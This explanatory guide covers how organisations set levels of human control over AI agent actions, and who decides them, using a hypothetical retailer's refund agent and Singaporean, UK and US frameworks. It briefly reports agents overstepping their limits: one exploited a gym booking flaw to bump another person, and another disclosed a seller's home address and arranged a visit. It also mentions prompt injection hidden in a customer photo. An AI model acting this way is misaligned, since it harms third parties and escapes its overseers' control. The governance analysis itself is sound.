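# Choosing the level of human control in an AI product: who decides and how

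## The three modes: recommend, decide and autonomous

The level of human control in an AI product is how much a person must or can do before, during and after the system acts. The choice arises wherever AI software does work that ends in an action, such as sending a reply, paying an invoice or rejecting an application. Employees spend their days approving trivia if there is too much control, and an error reaches a customer before anyone has seen it if there is too little. Several people usually help make the choice, including the product owner (the person answerable for what the product does and for its business result), data scientists, lawyers and executives.

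An imaginary online retailer uses an AI agent in its customer chat. An agent here is a system that works through several steps towards a goal, using software tools such as a database search or a payment interface. The retailer's agent answers questions about orders, pays refunds and closes accounts that it flags as possibly fraudulent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy and concludes that the customer should get $40 back. The retailer can choose among three control levels, which differ in what happens next if no employee does anything.

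In Recommend mode, the agent proposes a refund, which is paid only after a reviewer, the person who approves, changes or rejects the agent's outputs, lets it through. In Decide mode, the agent pays the refund, and the payment stands unless a supervising employee stops or reverses it. In Autonomous mode, the agent also pays, but no employee is assigned to watch that case. The retailer may audit a sample of refunds a month later, which is too late to hold up an individual payment.

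If the reviewer does nothing, the refund is held in Recommend mode but paid in Decide mode. The distinction between Decide and Autonomous is less clear, because both modes pay the refund if nobody acts. It depends on whether a specific person sees the case in time and has a working way to stop it. If a retailer claims Decide mode but has nobody on shift between midnight and six, its agent runs in Autonomous mode during those hours.

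### Other names for the levels

Many organisations describe the same choice by where a human stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes three positions. With a human in the loop, the system only supplies recommendations or input, and no decision takes effect until a person actively approves it. For example, a doctor may use AI to list possible diagnoses but still makes the diagnosis. With a human over the loop (some write "on the loop"), a person monitors the system and can take control when the model fails or something unexpected happens. With the human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it.

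These terms correspond fairly well to Recommend, Decide and Autonomous, but they are easy to misread, as PDPC's own examples show. Its example of a human over the loop is a satellite navigation system that offers several routes and lets the driver pick one. If the driver ignores it, the car takes none of the proposed turns, so by the test of inaction this is Recommend mode. PDPC also describes an online shop that suggests food products to customers, and places the human out of the loop there, although the shopper still decides whether to buy. That classification is right because the action in question is showing the suggestion, and no employee approves it. A "recommendation engine" can therefore run in Autonomous mode.

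In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) divide the range more finely, into five levels based on the user's role. They imagine asking one agent, at each level, to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

- An operator plans the work herself, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when she asks.
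- A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some tasks for herself and can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- A consultant comments on the plan and the findings, and the agent revises them, but she may have no means of taking over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs her consent to a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. She has no other influence on the work.

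Singapore's newer guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on that scheme and reduces it to four degrees of human involvement. It comes from the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as the PDPC under Singapore's data protection law, so one regulator has published two vocabularies in about six years. In the first degree, the human approves every action. In the second, the agent asks before significant steps, such as any payment, and the human can step in at any time. In the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as before a payment above a preset sum. In the fourth, it never asks, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

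| User's role in Feng and colleagues | Degree of involvement in IMDA | Human's position in PDPC | Mode, by the test of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | In the loop | Recommend |
| Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | Over the loop (rough) | Recommend at steps that need approval, Decide between them (rough) |
| Consultant | Agent and human collaborate (rough) | Over the loop (rough) | Recommend where the agent waits for an answer, Decide elsewhere (rough) |
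| Approver | Agent operates, human approves | In the loop at critical steps only (rough) | Recommend at critical steps, Decide or Autonomous for the rest (rough) |
| Observer | Agent operates, human observes | Out of the loop (rough) | Autonomous |

Most of the rough matches arise because Feng and colleagues and IMDA describe how a person works with a whole agent, whereas the test of inaction applies to one action at a time. For example, an approver's agent may ask for consent to a purchase, which it handles in Recommend mode, and then take twenty smaller steps in another mode without asking. IMDA's second degree also merges two of the five roles, since the human may either take over the agent's work, as a collaborator can, or pause it and request changes, as a consultant can. PDPC's definition excludes any override, while Feng and colleagues give the observer an off-switch, though using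 it stops all of the agent's activity, which is very different from supervising an individual case.

The meaning of numbered levels varies even more between schemes. In *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within its limited service area. At level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user still approves consequential actions. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, has its own five levels, which also take account of an agent's permissions and the data it can access. A policy that requires "level 4" or "a human in the loop" also needs to specify what the system does when nobody responds.

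### The work before the decision

The three modes concern the point at which an action takes effect, but much of what shapes the action happens earlier. Older research on automation covers those earlier stages better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system.

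Two versions of the refund agent can both be in Recommend mode, since neither can pay a refund without an employee, and still leave the employee with different work. The first collects the order record and the customer's photograph, compares them with the policy and suggests a $40 refund, with a button to approve it. The employee checks the agent's conclusion using evidence that the agent chose. The second collects the same material and marks the relevant clause of the policy but leaves the amount blank, so the employee has to decide how much to refund.

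Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their primary criterion was automation's effect on human performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination. Their secondary criteria were reliability and the severity of an action's consequences. Sheridan later doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could become a science. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". His doubt is a reason for some caution about any formula for choosing a control level.

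### Autonomy, action-space and capability

IMDA distinguishes two properties of an agent that discussions of control often conflate. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and the level of human involvement.

IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with two versions of a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change files or reach outside systems, so it has considerable autonomy within a small action-space. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has a much larger action-space and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction between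 autonomy and agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision.

A system in Autonomous mode can have almost no freedom over its steps. For example, the retailer's agent may answer order-status questions from a fixed script with nobody watching. When the agent suspects fraud, the retailer might use Recommend mode, letting it examine records in any order but requiring approval before it closes an account.

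The distinction also gives the product owner two ways to limit harm. If she is worried about wrong refunds, she can require approval for each payment, or she can take away the payment tool and have the agent pass the request to a colleague. Approval takes reviewers' time on every case. Removing the tool gives up automated payment, but it works even when a reviewer is careless. This second approach is harder to enforce with agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser. As IMDA notes, such an agent can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing, so if it can open the refund page, it can issue refunds without a refund tool.

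Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its capabilities or surroundings. Their five sketches of autonomy levels all use the same model, tools, computer and request. A highly capable agent can consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They concede that capability may influence autonomy, and the sketches are illustrations that were not tested to find which level works best. Still, their argument is enough to show that a higher score on a skill test does not by itself move a product from Recommend to Decide.

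Autonomy and capability are harder to measure separately than to define separately. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The least involvement that suffices indicates the agent's level of autonomy. They would also like outside bodies to certify an agent's maximum level. But an agent can fail the first round either because it cannot do the task or because its developers built it to wait for an approval that never comes. A product team could tell which only from the record of what the user did in the later rounds.

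### One product, several control levels

Companies already set different levels of human control within a single product. PDPC describes Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting and analysing the effect of regulation. Suade keeps a human in the loop for the system's suggestions on compliance, because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and a mistake could be expensive. It places the human over the loop for tuning the model. By default, the model is set to raise false alarms rather than miss items, but users who want the opposite can adjust it.

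Dayos, a business automation company in IMDA's case studies, uses three levels of control for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own account of a platform it sells, and it includes a saving in licence fees but no error rates. The case is good evidence that a firm can run several levels side by side, but it gives little support for the particular levels Dayos chose.

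In the Dayos arrangement, password-reset tickets are in Autonomous mode even though the employee who asked for the reset confirms the agent's proposal. She is the customer of the service and does not review the agent's work on the company's behalf. The security changes fall outside all three modes because the system is not allowed to handle them. A product owner can always exclude an action in this way, though the option is easy to forget when discussing degrees of autonomy.

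The unit that receives a control level is therefore the action class, a group of similar actions in one product that the organisation assesses together. The refund agent has three:

- Answering order-status questions. The agent reads the order database and writes a message. A mistake may leave a customer waiting at home for a parcel that is still in the warehouse.
- Paying refunds. The agent sends money out through the payment system. A wrong payment costs the retailer money that it may struggle to recover, and a wrong refusal leaves the customer out of pocket.
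- Closing accounts for suspected fraud. The agent shuts a customer out and, in effect, accuses her of dishonesty. The retailer can reopen the account, but it may not win her back.

A single level of control for the whole product would suit at least one of these classes badly. If the whole product ran in Recommend mode, employees would have to approve every message about a late parcel. If it ran in Autonomous mode, an honest customer could lose her account without any employee looking at the case. PDPC suggests weighing the probability of harm against its severity, and the results differ across the three classes.

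The boundaries of a class are also a choice. Refunds could be divided by amount, following IMDA's example of a payment above a preset sum. A $15 refund and a $900 refund would then belong to different classes, with different control levels, although the agent uses the same payment tool for both.

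## What product owners, data scientists, lawyers and executives each contribute

To decide whether refunds under $50 can go out without approval, the retailer needs facts that no single employee has. The product owner knows how long an approval takes and what a delay costs. A data scientist knows how often the agent gets refunds wrong, and a lawyer knows whether the company may automate the decision at all. An executive can say how much loss the company will accept. *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out that one person may do several of these jobs in a smaller organisation.

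### Product owners

The product owner knows what an action is for and what happens before and after it. She can explain why the retailer wants to pay refunds quickly and who picks up a case when the agent stops. She also supplies the costs of each kind of mistake and of a review, which are used to compare the modes by expected cost. An undeserved $40 refund costs the retailer $40, refusing an honest customer may lose it years of orders, and having an employee check either case costs a few minutes' wages.

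The business side often has to manage the approval process as well. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Collibra's head of data privacy and product compliance describes how the software company reviews proposed uses of AI. The business stakeholder takes a proposal through the review, answers each team's questions and records their requirements.

The product owner should propose how to divide the product's actions into classes and which mode each class gets, because she sees the whole workflow and will answer for the result. She remains accountable for tasks that software performs. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) states this principle in its subtitle: "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". The study, which surveyed 731 product managers and interviewed 15, concerns work that managers delegate to AI,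 but the principle applies equally to products they launch.

The product owner's main bias is towards launching on time. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers described uncertainty, diffused responsibility and a lack of incentives as barriers to using generative AI responsibly. They tended to assume that someone else was handling it, relied on other teams to raise ethical problems, and often left the decision to their managers. A product owner who thinks this way may propose Autonomous mode because she believes somebody would have objected if it were unsafe.

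### Data scientists

A data scientist can say how the agent behaves across many cases, including ones the product owner has never seen. Suppose the data scientist tests it on 2,000 past refund requests and it gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 3%. In 200 of those requests the customer wrote through a translation tool, and the agent got 12% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the other 1,800. A product owner who hears only the average would set the same level of control for every customer. The product owner also needs to know how many errors were wrong payments and how many were wrong refusals, and which conditions produce them, such as dark photographs or orders that arrived in two parcels.

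Even a detailed error rate may not help a retailer judge an individual refund. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners, mostly in technical roles, in industries from telecoms to banking. A development lead in airline crew planning described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can reliably tell which ones are wrong. The data scientist should therefore also report whether the agent can identify its own doubtful cases. If it can, the retailer could send those cases to a reviewer and let the rest through.

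The data scientist judges whether the test evidence covers the proposed use. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The consultant concluded that the team had bypassed its own method of checking, not that autonomy was a mistake. This is one person's recollection, but the retailer could easily make the same mistake if it raised the refund agent's payment limit from $50 to $500 and relied on the old test results.

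Data scientists can also trust their measurements too much. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly. Among them, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists trusting charts they did not fully understand and using them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then justified the model with the ones they picked.

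One remedy is to have someone other than the developers run the tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations manage testing separately from development. It notes that testers sometimes report through the risk function or directly to executives. This makes it harder for a team that has spent a year on a model to overlook a bad result.

### Lawyers

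Lawyers identify prohibitions, which rule out a mode for a class of actions, and conditions, such as giving customers a way to reach an employee. They also advise on who is liable if the agent wrongly closes an account or promises a refund that the policy does not allow, which may depend partly on the contract with the agent's supplier. IMDA advises companies to cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in these contracts, and to reconsider whether the deployment meets their risk tolerance if the terms leave gaps.

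A lawyer cannot do this from a description such as "AI-assisted refunds with human oversight". At Collibra, the legal team relies on the analytics team for information about a model's accuracy and the source and quality of its data. The business side explains the model's purpose, the decisions that will follow from its output and the ways someone could misuse it. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) studied these needs for medical AI tools. The researchers gave lawyers fact patterns matched to their expertise, collected their legal memos and interviewed them individually. They then drew each analysis as a flowchart and marked where it connected with the tool's design. For the refund agent, the lawyer would need to know whether an employee sees an account closure before it takes effect and can prevent it.

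The lawyer should decide which options the law rules out and what conditions apply to the rest. The business should choose among the lawful options. Collibra's privacy head, who works on the legal side, likewise writes that the legal team cannot give approval alone. Legal conditions can still reshape a product. If the lawyer requires a way to reach a human, for example, the retailer must build a queue and staff it. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) argues that lawyers help to create AI systems and that this role goes unrecognised.

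Lawyers have reason to be cautious, since a lawsuit is more visible than the hours an automated process would have saved. They may also value an approval step for the record it leaves, whether or not anyone reads the cases. Deng and colleagues point to legal scholarship on "symbolic compliance", in which companies respond to a vague legal duty by setting up procedures, and courts treat those procedures as evidence of diligence even where practice has not changed. A retailer could put refunds in Recommend mode for this reason and end up with an employee who approves them without reviewing them.

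### Executives

Executives can compare the refund agent with the company's other risks, so they supply the risk tolerance. A product team can use that tolerance only if it is specific, such as "We will accept up to $20,000 a month in wrong refunds, and no customer loses an account without an employee looking at the case." A general statement like "We take customer trust seriously" does not help the team set a refund limit.

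It is less clear how far executives should go beyond such limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that a board or governance council set the permitted level of autonomy for each class of task, and the value above which someone reviews an action. An AI governance officer and the heads of business functions then turn these limits into policy. A board could set limits for the refund agent's three action classes, but it would struggle in a company with hundreds of classes. It seems more practical for executives to set a maximum level of autonomy and for product owners to propose a level below it.

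Executives should also decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable, but it doesn't specify who should decide. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. This is sensible because whoever accepts the risk should be able to postpone the launch or pay for more reviewers, and a product owner usually has less freedom to do either.

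An executive may see the savings from automation in the budget but no record of the harm to customers. According to Deng and colleagues, staff in many studies met resistance from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some executives also have too little control over the systems they answer for. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites an IBM report from June 2026 in which two-thirds of surveyed chief information and technology officers said they were in this position. IBM sells AI products and services, so the figure deserves some caution.

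If executives don't set limits on AI use, employees will decide for themselves how to use it. A digital-platform lead in one government ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of the organisation's staff used generative AI every day while the relevant policies were still being written.

### Security staff, reviewers and the people affected

These four groups could agree on a control level and still miss something important, because none of them attacks the system, reviews its outputs all day or lives with its mistakes.

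Without security staff, the retailer is likely to mistake its average loss for its worst loss, because the 3% error rate came from ordinary requests. A fraudster who finds one kind of request that the agent wrongly approves can send it repeatedly. He might also use prompt injection, planting text that the agent treats as an instruction, perhaps inside the photograph of a kettle. Security staff can look for such weaknesses before launch by attacking the agent themselves (red teaming). They can also turn a written instruction into a technical limit. IMDA prefers access controls to prompts for this purpose, since an agent may ignore an instruction but cannot call a tool that the company has blocked.

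If the retailer doesn't consult the reviewers, it may plan for checks that nobody has time to do. Suppose the agent proposes 900 refunds a day and a proper check takes four minutes. That is 60 hours of work a day, or eight people working seven and a half hours each. If the plan provides for only three people, they have a minute and a half for each refund. The employees who handle refunds today could have warned the product owner about this, and about any evidence missing from the approval screen. The retailer still has to test whether they can do the review well.

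Affected customers know about harms that the company doesn't record. A wrong payment shows up in the accounts, but a customer who gives up after a wrong refusal may shop elsewhere. If the retailer relies on its own figures, it will underestimate the cost of refusals and may let the agent refuse refunds without review. Employees are not a good substitute for customers. Jakesch and colleagues (2022), one of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US population and found that the public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy.

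Companies have begun to consult users more, but Deng and colleagues found that this tends to happen after a team has settled the core features, and often through user-experience researchers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places the affected person outside the organisation, alongside regulators and auditors, with access to the system's records and a way to complain. Those rights matter once a decision has gone wrong. For customers to influence the control level, the retailer would have to consult them earlier, for example by interviewing people whose accounts it had closed by mistake.

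### Three published allocations of roles

The ICO, IMDA and the professional services firm PwC Singapore have each published a division of responsibilities for AI. The ICO's covers explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people who receive them. The regulator is reviewing that guidance after a change in UK data law. IMDA's is an illustration for any organisation that uses agents. PwC Singapore's, a case study in IMDA's framework, covers one application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports.

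| Contribution | ICO | IMDA | PwC Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | Product manager | Product teams | Use case owner |
| Building and testing | AI development team | Product teams | AI Factory, an internal development team |
| Law and compliance | Compliance teams, including the data protection officer | No team named | Technology Risk Management Team, as adviser |
| Security | No separate role | Cybersecurity teams | Technology Risk Management Team, as adviser |
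| Overall limits | Senior management | Key decision makers | Outside the four-way split |
| Using or reviewing outputs | Implementer | Users | End users and subject matter specialists |

The ICO gives the product manager the most to do. She defines the requirements, considers the effects on individuals and remains responsible until the organisation retires the system. Compliance teams and senior management should expect her to assure them that the system produces adequate explanations of its decisions. This is efficient, but the people checking the product then rely on the word of the person with the strongest interest in launching it. If a retailer used the same arrangement to set control levels, its lawyers and executives would also need to speak directly to the data scientists. The problem would remain if the retailer bought an AI agent from a supplier, because the ICO leaves primary responsibility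 with the organisation that uses the system.

IMDA's illustration is the only one of the three with a separate security team and the only one without a legal or compliance role. The same framework recommends human approval for actions that may trigger liability, but neither a product manager nor a penetration tester is well placed to identify those actions. A company that copied the list unchanged could give an agent more autonomy than the law allows. IMDA says that organisations differ and that its list is only an illustration, so a company could add a lawyer without contradicting the framework.

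PwC Singapore assigns responsibility for oversight most clearly. The use case owner must make sure that suitable human oversight is in place, while the risk team advises on controls and regulatory requirements. The AI Factory monitors the underlying model for changes so that users do not have to. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it, which puts the application in Recommend mode. These specialists also want the report finished, so they have some reason to hurry. That may be acceptable for an internal draft, but in the refund agent's case, a hurried check could harm a customer who has no part in the process.

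NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework does not assign the decision about human control to particular job titles. Under Govern 3.2, organisations should define and differentiate the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. To put this into practice, NIST suggests separate proficiency standards for operating and overseeing a system. It also suggests that organisations check how far they have documented the appropriate level of human involvement, and set policies that relate the arrangement to their risk tolerance. Elsewhere, it advises teams to record whether an application will support or replace human decisions.

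Small teams can easily confuse using an agent with overseeing it. An employee who approves refunds all day is using the agent to get through her queue. Someone else should check whether she rejects enough of its proposals and whether the agent's mistakes are changing. If the retailer calls both jobs "human oversight" and gives them to the same person, the checking probably won't get done.

### How the groups work together in practice

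Most of what researchers know about these relationships comes from asking people about them. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues conducted 26 interviews with people from 19 organisations on four continents. Three of the interviewees worked in legal roles. At that time, companies often gave responsible AI work to individuals informally. Deng and colleagues describe a shift since about 2023 towards specialist jobs, written procedures and committees with members from several departments.

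The evidence is also uneven across roles. Deng and colleagues list product managers, legal teams and executives among the groups that need more study, so data scientists are the best documented of the four. They also note that most of the studies concern older predictive systems, so the findings may not fully apply to agents. Some recent research looks beyond technical staff. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) included people from marketing operations and customer support, but not machine learning engineers.

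The groups have persistent trouble communicating with each other. Engineers and data scientists often lack training in explaining fairness results to managers and compliance staff, according to Deng and colleagues. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. At the retailer, a lawyer might ask for "meaningful human review" of account closures, expecting the reviewer to see the customer's side of the story. An engineer could reasonably believe that adding an approval button met the request.

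Better forms may not solve this. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers joined a technology organisation that wanted to spread responsible AI ("RAI") practices. They sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, and held five formal interviews. They had intended to improve templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them was the more pressing problem. The study covers only one organisation, but the attitude in its title would matter at the retailer too. A data scientist who thinks RAI does not apply to her model may report the 3% error rate and never look at the translated messages.

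Product teams also have more power than the people who advise them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how product teams can block or enable the work of AI ethics staff in companies. Time pressure adds to the product team's power. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This suggests that a lawyer or tester needs both an invitation to the meeting where the control level is chosen and some way to delay a launch until the team has answered her objection.

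### Whether early legal involvement helps

Practitioners often recommend involving lawyers early. Collibra's privacy head claims in the IAPP article that getting every group's input in advance leads to better AI and speeds up innovation. The article includes no data to support this, and its author runs the kind of process it recommends.

There is still a good argument for consulting lawyers early. If the retailer's lawyer says before development begins that customers must be able to contest an account closure, the team can design a queue for those cases. If she says so the week before launch, the retailer must delay or launch without the queue. But a lawyer consulted early may have to assess an agent whose permissions and error rates nobody yet knows, and she may respond by demanding approval for everything. Collibra partly avoids this by reviewing the proposed use before the team builds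 the model, and again once the system is running.

The closest thing to a test is *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of one startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act, adapted them with the chief technology officer and presented them to the development team in a workshop. The developers compared the requirements with their current practice, suggested ways to meet them and set priorities. They favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those concerned with verification as box-ticking.

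Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study gives some support to explaining legal duties to engineers instead of sending them a list, but it does not show that early legal involvement leads to a better control level. They surveyed the team before and after the workshop and followed the implementation of three requirements, but had no comparison team. A governance officer, not a company lawyer, led the work. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, which reduces but does not remove the risk of bias.

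So far, the case for early legal involvement rests on reasoning and professional opinion. A proper test would compare similar products whose lawyers joined at different stages, measuring how often each company later had to change a control level, how many customers complained and how long the launch took.

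## Sorting a product's actions by risk

The retailer can begin by sorting the refund agent's actions according to the harm each could do. This takes a spreadsheet and a few people who know the product, and it has four steps:

1. List the action classes.
2. Rate each class for the severity of the harm a mistake would cause and for the probability of that harm.
3. Adjust the rating for reversibility (how fully and cheaply the company can undo the action) and for whether a person can realistically review it.
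4. Assign Recommend, Decide or Autonomous mode, or keep the action away from the AI altogether.

### Listing actions and harms

A team that identifies a product's actions from the agent's list of tools will miss some. When the agent refuses a refund to an honest customer, it calls no payment tool, but the customer still loses $40. Refusals therefore belong on the list of actions to sort, alongside payments.

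Harms are harder to list, because everyday tasks can go wrong in ways nobody expected. IMDA's chief executive gave some examples in October 2026, when the regulator announced an agent-testing guide whose first step is to identify risks. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), one agent exploited a vulnerability in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another agent was handling a marketplace sale and gave the buyer the seller's home address, then arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A team asked to rate "book a gym class" would probably have called it harmless. At the retailer, the equivalent would be an order-status message that gives one customer another customer's address.

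The team should rate each action as if nobody will check it. Otherwise, the team may rate account closures as low-risk because an employee approves them, then use that rating to justify removing the approval step.

### Singapore's probability-severity matrix

For the rating step, PDPC proposed a matrix in its 2020 framework. One axis is the severity of the harm a decision could cause to a person or an organisation, and the other is the probability of that harm. Each axis is divided into low and high, which gives four cells.

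PDPC assigns levels of human involvement only in its example of the online shop described earlier, and even there it leaves both high-severity cells empty. It keeps the human out of the loop whether poor food suggestions are rare or common, because a shopper can ignore them.

PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a two-page summary, goes a little further by arranging the three positions along a line, from out of the loop where the severity and probability of harm are low to in the loop where both are high. But a single line has no obvious place for a harm that is severe but unlikely.

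The 2020 framework says that, besides severity and probability, companies may consider whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the affected person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. What counts as harm also depends on the business, and could be a wrong diagnosis at a hospital or a recommendation for the wrong shirt at a clothing shop. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises companies to let a person take control, or to make sure the system can shut down safely where human control is impossible.

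*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a matrix with three levels on each axis and assigns a level of human control to each cell. One axis is how much the system influences a decision compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which depends on how severe and probable the harm is and whether someone could detect the error before it causes harm. A bank's loan model scores high on both, so a loan officer keeps the final say. A model that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequences, so teachers or counsellors review its output before acting. A system that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so it runs by itself under supervision.

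Detectability is a useful addition, since the retailer will notice wrong payments more easily than wrong refusals. The influence axis is harder to apply, because a system's influence depends partly on how closely people review its output, and the company is still trying to decide how close that review should be. The scheme also has no Autonomous mode, so even a trivial action needs someone to monitor it. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate their matrix with the three scenarios but do not test whether it leads to better choices.

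### Grab and Suade Labs

Two companies in PDPC's framework made opposite choices. Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, uses AI to make more than 5,000 matches between drivers and passengers a minute. Even if each check took only ten seconds, Grab would need over 800 people checking at any moment. The company also judged that a poor match often does little or no harm to life. It took the human out of the loop and continuously reviews the model's performance.

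Suade Labs kept a human in the loop for its regulatory software because the suggestions take expertise to interpret and a mistake could be expensive. Both reasons would apply even if the software were nearly always right, because one bad suggestion could leave a bank in breach of its obligations, and only someone who knows the rules would notice.

In each case, severity and feasibility support the same level of human control. Grab's allocations do little damage and come too fast for anyone to review, while Suade's suggestions could do serious damage if wrong, and a specialist presumably has time to read them. Neither company had to decide what to do about an action that is both dangerous and too fast to review.

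### Risk factors for agents

IMDA's 2026 framework lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more harmful or more likely. A May 2026 revision that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies added two of them, third-party supply and system complexity.

| Factor in IMDA | What it raises | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for error in the task | Impact | A payment needs more accuracy than a delivery estimate |
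| Access to sensitive data | Impact | The agent reads names, addresses and past orders |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | It could leak data to an outside service or pick up malicious instructions there |
| Write access and a wide range of tools | Impact | It only reads the order database, but it can send money and close accounts |
| Poor reversibility | Impact | The retailer may struggle to recover a payment |
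| Freedom to choose its own steps | Likelihood | It follows a script for order status but investigates fraud as it sees fit |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Judging whether a customer is dishonest is harder than finding a parcel |
| Supply by a third party | Likelihood | The retailer may be unable to inspect a bought-in agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents may interact in unexpected ways |

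IMDA does not weight these factors or say how many of them make an action high-risk, so they work better as a list of things to consider than as a formula. For example, when considering sensitive data, the retailer should ask whether the agent keeps memory between conversations, because it could then store one customer's address and repeat it to another.

System complexity can create problems that rating each agent separately would not reveal. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each does its job sensibly, but the first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks.

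The more serious a mistake would be, the more it matters whether the action can be reversed. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, and its examples include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, this would require an employee to approve every message about a late parcel. The retailer cannot unsend a wrong delivery date, but it can send a correction, and usually little harm follows.

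The list may change again. In October 2026, Singapore's government said that existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing how to adapt them to systems with more autonomy (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The fullest worked example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, the business automation company. Before its agent took over internal IT requests, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers, which determine how the agent works on a ticket and how much it may do alone.

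- Tier 1, the 60% of tickets that the agent handles without an engineer, contains those that Dayos considers low in severity and fully reversible. Besides password resets, these include access requests and status enquiries. If the requester objects to the agent's proposal instead of confirming it, the agent tries again. It records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, ready for the regular audit.
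- Tier 2, the 30% that need an engineer's approval, contains tickets of moderate severity that Dayos can only partly reverse, such as updates to the chart of accounts. The agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix for the engineer.
- Tier 3, the 10% that the agent may not handle, contains severe actions that are hard to reverse. Besides security changes, these include changes to permissions and releases of software into live use. Dayos plans to reconsider some of them once it has seen safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection work in practice.

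The method can therefore lead a company to decide against using AI for a task. A person may do the work instead, as in Tier 3, or ordinary software may. IMDA notes that a fixed, rule-based workflow suits some tasks better than an agent, and PDPC advises companies to consider alternatives without AI when responsible use would cost more than it brings in. The retailer might find that a parcel-tracking page answers most order-status questions.

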